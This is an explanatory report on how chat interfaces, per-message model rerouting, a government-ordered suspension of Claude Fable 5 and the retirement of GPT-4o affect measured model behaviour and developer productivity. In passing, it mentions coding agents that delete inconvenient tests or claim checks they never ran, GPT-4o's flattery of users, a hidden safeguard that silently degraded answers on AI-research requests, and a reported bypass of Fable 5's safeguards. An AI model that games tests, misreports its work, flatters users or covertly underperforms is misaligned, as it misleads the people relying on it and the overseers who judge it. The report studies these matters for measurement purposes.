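For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the prompt accounts for roughly the whole gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding the prompt moved the result away from the chat product's, and for Gemini it moved the result past the chat product's. The copies of the prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so these results don't rule out the real prompts as the cause. Across all nine benchmarks, adding the prompts barely changed the average size of the gap. Temperature and similar sampling settings made no significant difference on the two benchmarks where the team varied them.

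The interface can change which model scores higher. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%). Like Kirgis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues could not verify that both interfaces served the same weights.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both the chat product and the API, and the API versions scored lower on hostility and aggression. This suggests that chat versions don't reliably behave better than API versions, although a model's answers about itself may not predict how it treats users.

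In another study, some models gave higher ratings through the API and others gave higher ratings on the web. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15 through the API and an average of 36 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75 through the API and an average of 5.5 on the web, where 13 of 15 replies were just a zero. The researchers think the zeros were a malfunction, because one reply gave 40 and then added a 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the argument in all 15 web trials but rated it 25 in all 20 API trials.

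Scarso and colleagues used the companies' own APIs after finding that scores obtained through OpenRouter could differ from scores obtained directly by up to 10 points. Kirgis and colleagues accessed GPT-4o and GPT-5 through OpenRouter, which may have added another difference.

The same study found a change on only one interface. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's web ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. By November 8–11 they had settled at around 71, while its API average stayed at 24.8. The API serves as a comparison group, and its stability suggests that xAI changed something specific to the web product. The researchers suspect the system prompt, because Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to it. But the web product may instead have started sending requests to a different model, Grok 4 Fast, which gave a similar 70 through the API later in November.

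### Swapping the model for one request

Routing can change the model for some requests but not others. For example, by late September 2025 OpenAI was testing a system in ChatGPT that rerouted sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gave signs of acute distress as an example of what would trigger a switch. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley said that the system chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary.

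CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reports that in October OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to the newly updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI later confirmed in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had rerouted such conversations from other models to safer ones.

A user who chose GPT-4o could therefore get replies from two sets of weights in one conversation. Earlier replies also affect later ones, because GPT-4o's input includes the whole conversation. If a GPT-5 reply urges the user to sleep and call a doctor, GPT-4o's next reply may be more cautious too.

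Anthropic reroutes some requests more openly. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automated checks ran on every request and blocked some, including requests for help with offensive cyberattacks. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. Constellation Research quoted Anthropic as saying that users would see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

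The complaints that month concerned a different safeguard, which was hidden. The system card for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. On June 11, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologized and would visibly switch these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. Before the change, anyone who tested Fable 5 on this kind of work could have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

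Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers decide which biology requests to reroute. The classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so two people who ask the same question can get different models. Rerouted biology requests now go to Opus 5 and rerouted cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's support page. Anthropic has since added a similar labeled fallback for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

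*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers using the API have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves. So the same blocked question can get an answer from Opus in the app but a refusal through the API.

### How routing dilutes a measured difference

Suppose an old model flatters users in 40% of its replies and a new one in 10%, a difference of 30 points. The provider sends a random 30% of the old model's requests to the new one. People who choose the old model then get flattery in 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31% of replies, and the measured difference shrinks to 21 points. In general, if the provider reroutes a share r of requests at random,

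measured difference = (1 − r) × true difference

If providers rerouted requests at random, a researcher who knows r could divide the observed difference by 1 − r to recover the true difference. But providers reroute sensitive requests, and the models may differ most on those.

Suppose 20% of messages are sensitive. The old model gives harmful replies to 50% of sensitive messages and 10% of the others, while the new model gives them to 10% and 5%, respectively. Across all messages, the old model's rate is 18% and the new model's is 6%, a difference of 12 points. If the new model answers all the sensitive messages, the rate for people who chose the old model falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10%. Rerouting a fifth of the messages therefore reduces the measured difference by two-thirds, to 4 points. Dividing by 0.8, the share of messages the old model still answers, would give 5 points, still far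 below 12.

Dilution also depends on how long a switch lasts. OpenAI switched models for single messages, but in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If classifiers flag 2% of messages at random in 20-turn conversations, another model writes 2% of the replies under OpenAI's approach, while Opus writes about 19% under Anthropic's if nobody switches back.

Routing may explain part of the gap that Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-4o. They ran their API conversations in early October, when ChatGPT was already rerouting sensitive messages, and found no indication that the router was active on the API. If the chat conversations took place around the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o. In the chat product, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behavior in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis,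 but in none of the five about conspiracies. A system that screens for distress might not flag conversations about conspiracies. One grader wrote that a GPT-4o conversation "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o".

The numbers fit this explanation only loosely. If the substitute behaved like GPT-5 in the chat product, it wrote about half of the replies based on the scores for negative behavior, since (12.70 − 7.40) / (12.70 − 2.26) = 0.51. The same calculation gives 27% for sycophancy and 95% for help referral. Noise could explain some of this spread, as could a router that picks the messages most likely to need a referral. It is harder to explain why the gap between GPT-4o in the chat product and in the API disappeared after turn 15, because a user deeper in a delusion should have triggered more rerouting.

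If routing was responsible, the interface effect in the table is partly a model effect, and the true difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat product was larger than 5.14. OpenAI could check this if it logged which model answered each message.

Anthropic's labels let outsiders record which model wrote each reply, so they can make this check themselves. But deleting the rerouted replies from only one model's results would remove its most sensitive requests and make it look safer. Dropping the same requests from both models' results would be fairer, though the comparison would then apply only to requests that the classifiers let through.

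## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's classifiers kept Fable 5 from answering some requests. In June 2026, a government order kept it from answering any for 19 days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for all customers and that its other models would stay available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone.

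The government imposed controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The suspension lasted 19 days according to Anthropic's dates, though Bove (2026) reported two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Sobhan (2026) reported about three in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

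### Why an outside order helps

When developers upgrade by choice, those who switch may differ from those who don't, and they may give the new model different work. Hua's study of the suspension shows this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, on the code-sharing site GitHub. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, when developers could use either model, 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 were merged into the project within a week, compared with 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. A leaderboard based on those figures would have ranked the older model higher, but most of the gap came from who chose each model. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.9, which could easily be chance.

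The suspension removed that choice for everyone, whatever their work or skill. Unlike a provider's rollback of a misbehaving model, it also had nothing to do with how well Fable 5 wrote code for them. Because the order took effect immediately, developers had no time to finish their hardest tasks with Fable 5 or to move to another model in advance.

Some self-selection remains, because the developers who lost Fable 5 were those who had tried it in its first three days, and they may be unusually keen on new tools. Difference-in-differences corrects for this only if their differences from other developers are stable over time.

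The return of access was a messier change than its removal because the restored product was more restricted and, for many developers, more expensive. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, sending them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7 and had to pay for it with usage credits after that.

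### The design of the study

Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming the model that helped write it, and some developers copy this line into their pull request descriptions. Hua used these descriptions to find 297 developers who had opened a pull request naming Fable 5 before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between May 26 and July 15 but did not name Fable 5 in the samples Hua collected.

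The study divides this period into four phases and leaves out the days right after each switch, when a pull request might contain code written with the previous model. The main outcome is the seven-day merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within a week of being opened. Hua estimated the effect with this regression:

Y = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

Y is 1 if the pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The developer effect, αᵢ, accounts for differences between developers, since some merge nearly everything while others work on stricter projects. The day effect, γₜ, removes anything that affected both groups equally on a given day, such as a weekend or a slowdown in Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's users moved to it. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 group's pull requests before the release, during the first three days of access and after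 access returned. The suspension has no term because it is the baseline. Each β therefore measures how much higher the group's merge rate was in that phase than during the suspension, after subtracting the change in the comparison group. The error term, ε, is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

The main estimate is what Hua calls the reversal contrast, (β₁ + β₃)/2, the average of the two phases with Fable 5 relative to the suspension. The coefficient β₀ is a placebo test because it compares two phases in which nobody had Fable 5. It should be close to zero if the two groups would have followed parallel trends.

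### A small and uncertain effect

Developers did switch models. During the suspension, 74.6% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. The table shows how much the group used Fable 5 and how its merge rate compared with the suspension. Hua gives the coefficients for the two phases with access only after adjusting them for use, so the figures of 0.7 and 2.2 come from reversing that adjustment:

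| Phase in 2026 | Fable 5 available | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | Merge rate relative to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 – June 9 | No | – | −2.6 points |
| June 9 – June 12 | Yes | 82.3% | about +0.7 |
| June 15 – June 30 | No | 0.9% | 0 (baseline) |
| July 2 – July 15 | Yes | 26.9% | about +2.2 |

The reversal contrast is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to Fable 5 may have slightly lowered the merge rate, had no effect on it, or raised it by a few points.

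The placebo estimate of −2.6 points also has an interval that includes zero (−6.2 to +1.1). But it is larger than the effect Hua was looking for, so the two groups may have diverged for reasons unrelated to Fable 5. Allowing for a steady weekly trend in the Fable 5 group barely changes the result, to +1.6 points.

The estimated merge rate rose by about 3.3 points when Fable 5 arrived, fell by 0.7 when it was removed and rose by 2.2 when it returned. All three changes are in the direction that would favor Fable 5, but they are not strong evidence, because each is small compared with its margin of error. The rate also rose more when Fable 5 returned than it had fallen when the model was removed, even though developers used it much less after its return.

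The 26.9% figure for that last phase includes pull requests from one developer who used a custom line that credited Claude without naming a model. Hua's figures imply that this person's pull requests made up more than a quarter of the group's total in that phase. Without them, the share naming Fable 5 would be about 37%, still far below 82.3%. The usage cap and the charge for credits may explain much of the drop.

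The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher in the two phases with access than during the suspension. Hua therefore divided the effect of access by 0.54 to estimate the effect of use, which was 2.7 points per pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The result also depends on how developers are weighted. The main analysis gives every pull request equal weight, so prolific developers dominate it. Giving every developer equal weight produces an estimate of 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +12.9. Hua argues that the data rule out gains above about 4 points from access to Fable 5. That is true of the average pull request, but a typical developer could have gained more.

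Hua reports 18 versions of the suspension estimate for merging and related outcomes, and only one is statistically significant. That version covers every pull request these developers opened, whether or not it named a model, and gives each developer equal weight. The gain was 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). With 18 versions, one significant result could well be chance, and most of the pull requests in this sample don't show which model, if any, helped write them.

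### Five upgrades that developers chose

The suspension was short, so Hua also examined developers who moved to a newer Claude model when Anthropic released one. This part of the study compares each developer's pull requests from the week before the release and the week after. It covers 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests across five upgrades.

In all five, the newer model scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that asks models to fix problems in real software projects and checks the fixes with automated tests:

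| Upgrade | Benchmark gain | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 points | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 points | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 points | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 points | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The combined change in merge rate was −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. This interval is much narrower than the one for the suspension, but the design is weaker because developers chose whether to switch. The merge rate also fell by 0.7 points among developers who stayed on another model, so part of the decline was probably unrelated to the upgrades.

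Hua weighted the five estimates by precision, and the published intervals imply that the upgrades from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and from 4.8 to 5 carry about 85% of the weight. The upgrade to Opus 4.7 showed the largest decline in the table, some of which could be due to the length limit that made Claude Code worse for a few days in April. But that upgrade carries only about 3% of the weight. Leaving it out would move the combined estimate from −0.9 to about −0.8, so the length limit doesn't explain the overall result.

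Hua also emphasizes that all five estimates are negative. But there were eight upgrades in the period, and the three that Hua left out all had positive estimates, of 1.7, 5.1 and 1.8 points. Hua's reasons for leaving them out did not depend on these results. Two had too few developers of the kind needed for another part of the analysis, and Hua had already looked at the data for the third. With all eight included, the change is −0.4 points (−1.4 to +0.6). There is still no sign of a large improvement, but the direction is much less consistent across all eight upgrades than across Hua's five.

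### What the merge rate could have shown

The results fit Hua's claim that models with higher benchmark scores did not get more work done, but they are also consistent with Fable 5 having helped in ways the merge rate does not measure.

The most obvious limit is a ceiling effect, meaning that there was little room for improvement. During the suspension, the Fable 5 group got 91.8% of all its pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could have helped with only the other 8.2%. The interval for the effect of access extends up to 4.3 points, more than half of that room, and the interval for the effect of use extends up to 8.0 points, nearly all of it. The suspension results therefore can't rule out that Fable 5 prevented most of the failures in the work it handled, although they give no good reason to believe that it did.

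In the upgrade analysis, 83.8% of the developers who switched had all their pull requests merged in the week before, so their merge rates could only stay the same or fall. To address this, Hua looked separately at developers who had at least one unmerged pull request. Their merge rate changed by −1.3 points compared with similar developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.3.

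Hua also tested outcomes with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and this share didn't change with access to Fable 5 or after the upgrades. The interval was wider for the suspension (−5.8 to +5.8 points) than for the upgrades (−1.9 to +1.8).

More room for the outcome to change doesn't help much if the outcome is insensitive to the quality of the model's work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from another account. The typical wait was under half an hour. Merging therefore mostly records that the developer, or a script acting for the developer, considered the work finished. If Fable 5 gets a feature right on the first attempt, while Opus 4.8 needs three corrections and an hour of the developer's time, a developer who opens the pull request only when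 the code works will produce one merge in either case, and the merge data won't include the extra hour.

The share of pull requests that failed automated checks is a better measure in this respect, because developers can't make a check pass by approving the code. About 19% of the pull requests with checks had at least one failure, so a better model had room to lower the share. After the upgrades, it changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). This may be the best evidence for Hua's conclusion, though developers and agents can run the same checks and fix failures before opening a pull request.

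Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older models could already do. If so, the newer models may be more capable, but the difference would appear only on harder tasks. Merged pull requests per week, a measure with no ceiling, rose by just 2.4% among developers who upgraded, compared with those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). That result fits the explanation, but the interval also includes a gain of 10%, which would matter to a software company.

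The sample may also be unrepresentative. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests whose code changes credited a Claude model and found that only 1.0% also named the model in the description. Those that did were merged about as often as other Claude Code work, which is some evidence that they were typical. But among the Fable 5 group's pull requests, the share that credited Claude at all fell from 16.5% in the three days after release to 6.7% during the suspension. Only 84 of the 297 developers opened one that month while Fable 5 was unavailable. Some may have moved their harder tasks to another company's agent. If so, the work left for Claude was easier, and Opus 4.8 would look better than it was.

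Finally, merge data doesn't show whether an agent misbehaved. A developer can merge code from an agent that deleted an inconvenient test, claimed to have run checks that it never ran or praised a poor design. The closest measure of hidden faults in Hua's data is how often merged changes were later reverted. Within 30 days, 17 of the Fable 5 group's 5,878 merged pull requests had been reverted, and the rate was 0.30% both for those naming Fable 5 and for those naming Opus 4.8. Seventeen cases are too few to compare the models, and most bad code is fixed without a formal revert. To learn whether a bad habit came from Fable 5 or from Claude Code, researchers would need session logs from before, during and after the suspension, like the ones Laurenzo's team kept.

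### The Copilot upgrade and the Italian ban

Two earlier studies used outside decisions about AI tools to estimate their effect on programmers, and both found changes where Hua found almost none.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) studied GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that launched in October 2021. Copilot supported Python but not R. Its underlying model could write both programming languages, but GitHub had left R out for business reasons. The study matched 1,187 Python packages with the same number of R packages and compared how many commits (saved code changes) each received per quarter. After the launch, commits to the Python packages rose by 28% to 40% relative to the R packages.

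They then looked for a further effect from an upgrade to Copilot's model, which they date to June 2022. Their estimates imply that the launch added about 5.6 commits per package each quarter and that packages gained another 2.1 per quarter after the upgrade, mostly edits to existing code. They may have been able to detect a change partly because a count of commits, unlike a merge rate, has no ceiling.

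It is doubtful that the model caused the additional rise. On June 21, 2022, GitHub (2022) opened Copilot, until then in a preview program, to all developers and made it free for maintainers of popular open-source projects. The Python packages in the study came from a list of the 2,000 most popular, and many of their maintainers probably qualified for free access. R packages couldn't benefit in the same way, so the comparison between languages doesn't remove this effect. The GitHub (2023) post that the researchers cite for the upgrade gives June 2022 as the month Copilot launched for individuals but gives no such date for the new model. The rise may therefore reflect more people using Copilot rather than a better model. Yeverechyahu and colleagues also followed projects, not individual developers, so new contributors may have made some of the additional commits.

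The Italian case resembles the Fable 5 suspension more closely because a government cut off access. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over four working days before the ban and four after it.

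Overall output did not change detectably. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, output and the measure of merged pull requests both rose after ChatGPT disappeared. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 23%. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes, though this result was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down with code whose faults they could not recognize, or may have distracted them.

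The ban cut off access much less completely than the suspension did. Italians could still use Copilot, and they could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Searches for these services jumped within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't see who had used ChatGPT before the ban or who kept using it, whereas Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone and Hua could see its name almost disappear from the pull requests. The ban also removed a tool rather than replacing one model with another, so its effect is little evidence of how much the choice of model matters.

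The Italian result also changed with the analysis. The first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), grouped users by whether they listed an organization and reported a brief fall in productivity. The revised version grouped them by experience and reported a rise among the less experienced.

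## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and what its users said they lost

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users wrote that they had lost a friend. Most of the evidence about that loss comes from online posts, which are harder to interpret than the merge data showing that developers who lost Fable 5 kept merging code at much the same rate.

### Removed, restored and retired

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Protests began within hours, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Altman said suddenly removing old models had been a mistake, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's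 Day*. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also said that it had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In May, OpenAI announced the retirement of two more old models, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for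 o3.

The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how much people wanted GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have chosen the model, because the free plan no longer included it. Subscribers had to select it manually, and since September ChatGPT had been sending some of their sensitive messages to other models. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

The sequence resembles a reversal design, with the old model, a new one, the old one again and then another new one. It is informative about users because their circumstances differed at each step. In August, everyone lost GPT-4o at once without warning, so the first complaints mixed dislike of GPT-5 with anger at the surprise. Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o after its return had at least been able to try GPT-5. In February, users had some notice, and the successor was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had tried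 to make warmer. If the surprise had been the main problem, the second removal should have caused less protest.

Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement. This is some evidence that surprise was not the main cause, but by then the protesters had been organizing for six months and had reason to expect this removal to be final. Free users could serve as a comparison group because they lost GPT-4o in August and never got it back. OpenAI could check whether free users' use of ChatGPT recovered as they got used to GPT-5, or whether use recovered more among subscribers who could return to GPT-4o.

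GPT-4o's behavior in its last two weeks may not have been typical of the model either, because its system prompt may have changed. A Reddit user shared what they said was a new system prompt instructing GPT-4o to describe the move to newer models as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The Daily Dot reproduced the text, but nobody appears to have verified it.

### What users wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied English posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. Two researchers read every post and found that 27% expressed relational attachment, such as grief for a companion, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, meaning the user had built work around the model. These figures include the 6% that expressed both, so about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither.

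One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A third said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Some people objected mainly to having no say. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Relational language was no more common in those 31 posts than in the others. This suggests that attachment and anger at the imposed change were partly separate, though the sample is very small.

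Wu's study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to classify posts written in many languages over eight months. About 40% of the posts with clear enough content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Among these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, with some posts counted under two reasons.

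Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected posts from only the first two days after the removal, because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without giving outsiders a way to identify the version. In any study lasting several weeks, a change in users' attitudes could be a response to a different model.

The share of posts that expressed attachment varies widely between the three studies:

| Study | Posts | Dates | Posts expressing attachment |
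|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 from 381 accounts, #keep4o on X, English | August 6–14, 2025 | 27% |
| Wu | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts, #keep4o on X, 38 languages | August 2025 – March 2026 | 15% of the 57,419 with clear content |
| Naito | 150, over 90% from X, found by searching for the model's name | August 8–9, 2025 | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English |

Part of the variation comes from definitions. Wu counted relationships only when the user gave them as a reason for keeping the model, while Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone. Naito attributes the large gap between Japanese and English posts to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the two groups may also differ in age, in how they used ChatGPT or in who posts about it on X.

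These studies can show the range of losses that people described, but their percentages don't estimate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. People who post under #keep4o mostly want the model back, while those who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The number of upset users can't be worked out from the number of posters either, because the share who posted is unknown. If one in 10 posted, Wu's 6,270 accounts would stand for about 63,000 upset users, but if one in 1,000 posted, they would stand for more than 6 million. The posts also come disproportionately from the keenest protesters, since the average account in Wu's sample posted about 10 times.

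In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) also found a backlash in a broader sample of posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, which was not limited to protesters. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst reaction to any OpenAI release in the study. Negative posts had already been increasing, but a rise of 10.3 points would have taken about 89 weeks at the long-term rate. Some users complained about losing a companion, and others about broken writing and coding workflows. The backlash partly subsided with GPT-5.1. Reddit users who discuss AI are not typical of ChatGPT's users, and sentiment about a release covers much more than the removal of GPT-4o.

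### Whether newer models had less empathy

A common complaint was that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included panic attacks, a lonely retiree who grows dependent on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each scenario had 10 user messages, and the researchers ran it five times on each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated grader scored every reply from 1 to 10 on several dimensions:

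| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at recognizing that a user was in danger but worse on advice safety, which measures whether a model avoids harmful advice and leaves medical questions to professionals. Both differences were significant.

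The models differed more at some moments than their average scores show. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally empathetic, although Keeman and Keeman call the scores "statistically identical". If we treat the conversations as independent, their published figures imply that GPT-5-mini's average was between 0.13 points lower and 0.33 points higher than GPT-4o's, so a large drop on this measure is unlikely. It is less clear whether the test measured what people missed.

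The system prompt is one reason to doubt this result. Keeman and Keeman kept it short to compare the models' default behavior, but it told every model to provide emotional support and to "be warm". If GPT-4o was warm without being asked and GPT-5-mini was warm only on request, this prompt would have hidden the difference. The median empathy score was also 9 out of 10 for all three models, a ceiling effect that left little room for differences to show.

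The test used different models from the ones users were comparing. Its newer model was GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family, but most people who complained had moved from GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model or, later, to GPT-5.2. OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of GPT-4o's 2025 versions, so the version tested may have been older than the one people missed. The test also used the API, and the earlier audit of delusional conversations found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently there than in ChatGPT.

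The grader was EmpathyC, a commercial tool from Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. The researchers disclose this, and that nobody has yet checked the grader's scores against those of human experts. Other research has found that automated graders can reward an apologetic style regardless of content. Keido Labs also benefits from a finding that users can't perceive important safety changes without such a tool.

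A different test is even less favorable to GPT-4o. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 8.57 for overall empathy and GPT-5.1 averaged 11.27. GPT-4o did less to show understanding or encourage people to say more, and it gave more advice, which the rubric penalizes. This may be consistent with its high score for advice safety, because a model can give a lot of cautious advice.

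*Mutual Wanting in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and presented this as objective support for what users had reported, but the score probably reflects a fault in the test. GPT-5's replies in that test were practically empty, with an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o.

If empathy didn't fall, the complaints must have another explanation. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best responses and forgot the rest. Their evidence is weak. GPT-4o's scores varied much more than GPT-5-mini's for crisis detection, but only slightly more for empathy. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied most, yet it had no comparable following. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true but leaves their idea untested.

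A simpler possibility is that people meant something other than clinical empathy. GPT-4o flattered users more than GPT-5 did in OpenAI's own tests, and users could easily experience less praise as less warmth. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) argue in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that a less sycophantic model is no improvement to people who valued the old one's effusive style. A rubric based on therapy might not reward that style at all.

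### Weights, product or habits

Users may have felt a loss because the weights changed, because the product around the model changed, or because they had built habits with one model. Those who said they had lost a unique personality were in effect attributing the loss to the weights. The retirement offers some support for this view, because existing conversations continued on newer models with their history intact. If that history had been enough to preserve a companion, these users should have found the same one the next day, but they said it was gone.

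In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, one user said that they and their companion "never lost each other in the shift from 4o to 5". For that person, the memories, instructions and shared style seem to have mattered more than the weights. Others in the community thought transferring a companion to GPT-5 was almost impossible. In about 22% of the discussions about models, users reported that a companion's personality drifted while the model version stayed the same. In those cases, OpenAI may have changed the product around the model, or users may have noticed ordinary variation between replies.

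The API could help distinguish the effects of GPT-4o's weights from those of the rest of ChatGPT. After February 13, former ChatGPT users could still use an older version of GPT-4o there, without ChatGPT's memory or system prompt. Finding their old companion again would be good evidence that the weights were enough to reproduce it. They would learn less if they couldn't find it, because the older version or the missing memories could be the reason. Few protesters focused on this option. In Wu's study, only 2.3% of the posts with clear content were mainly about alternatives, including the API.

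Habit is a less obvious explanation for the loss users described. Zhu and colleagues studied about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website in 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, such as whether they said "please" or wrote bare instructions. People kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations the average regular user had settled on two to four ways of asking. Requests for emotional support had the most distinctive phrasing of any task type.

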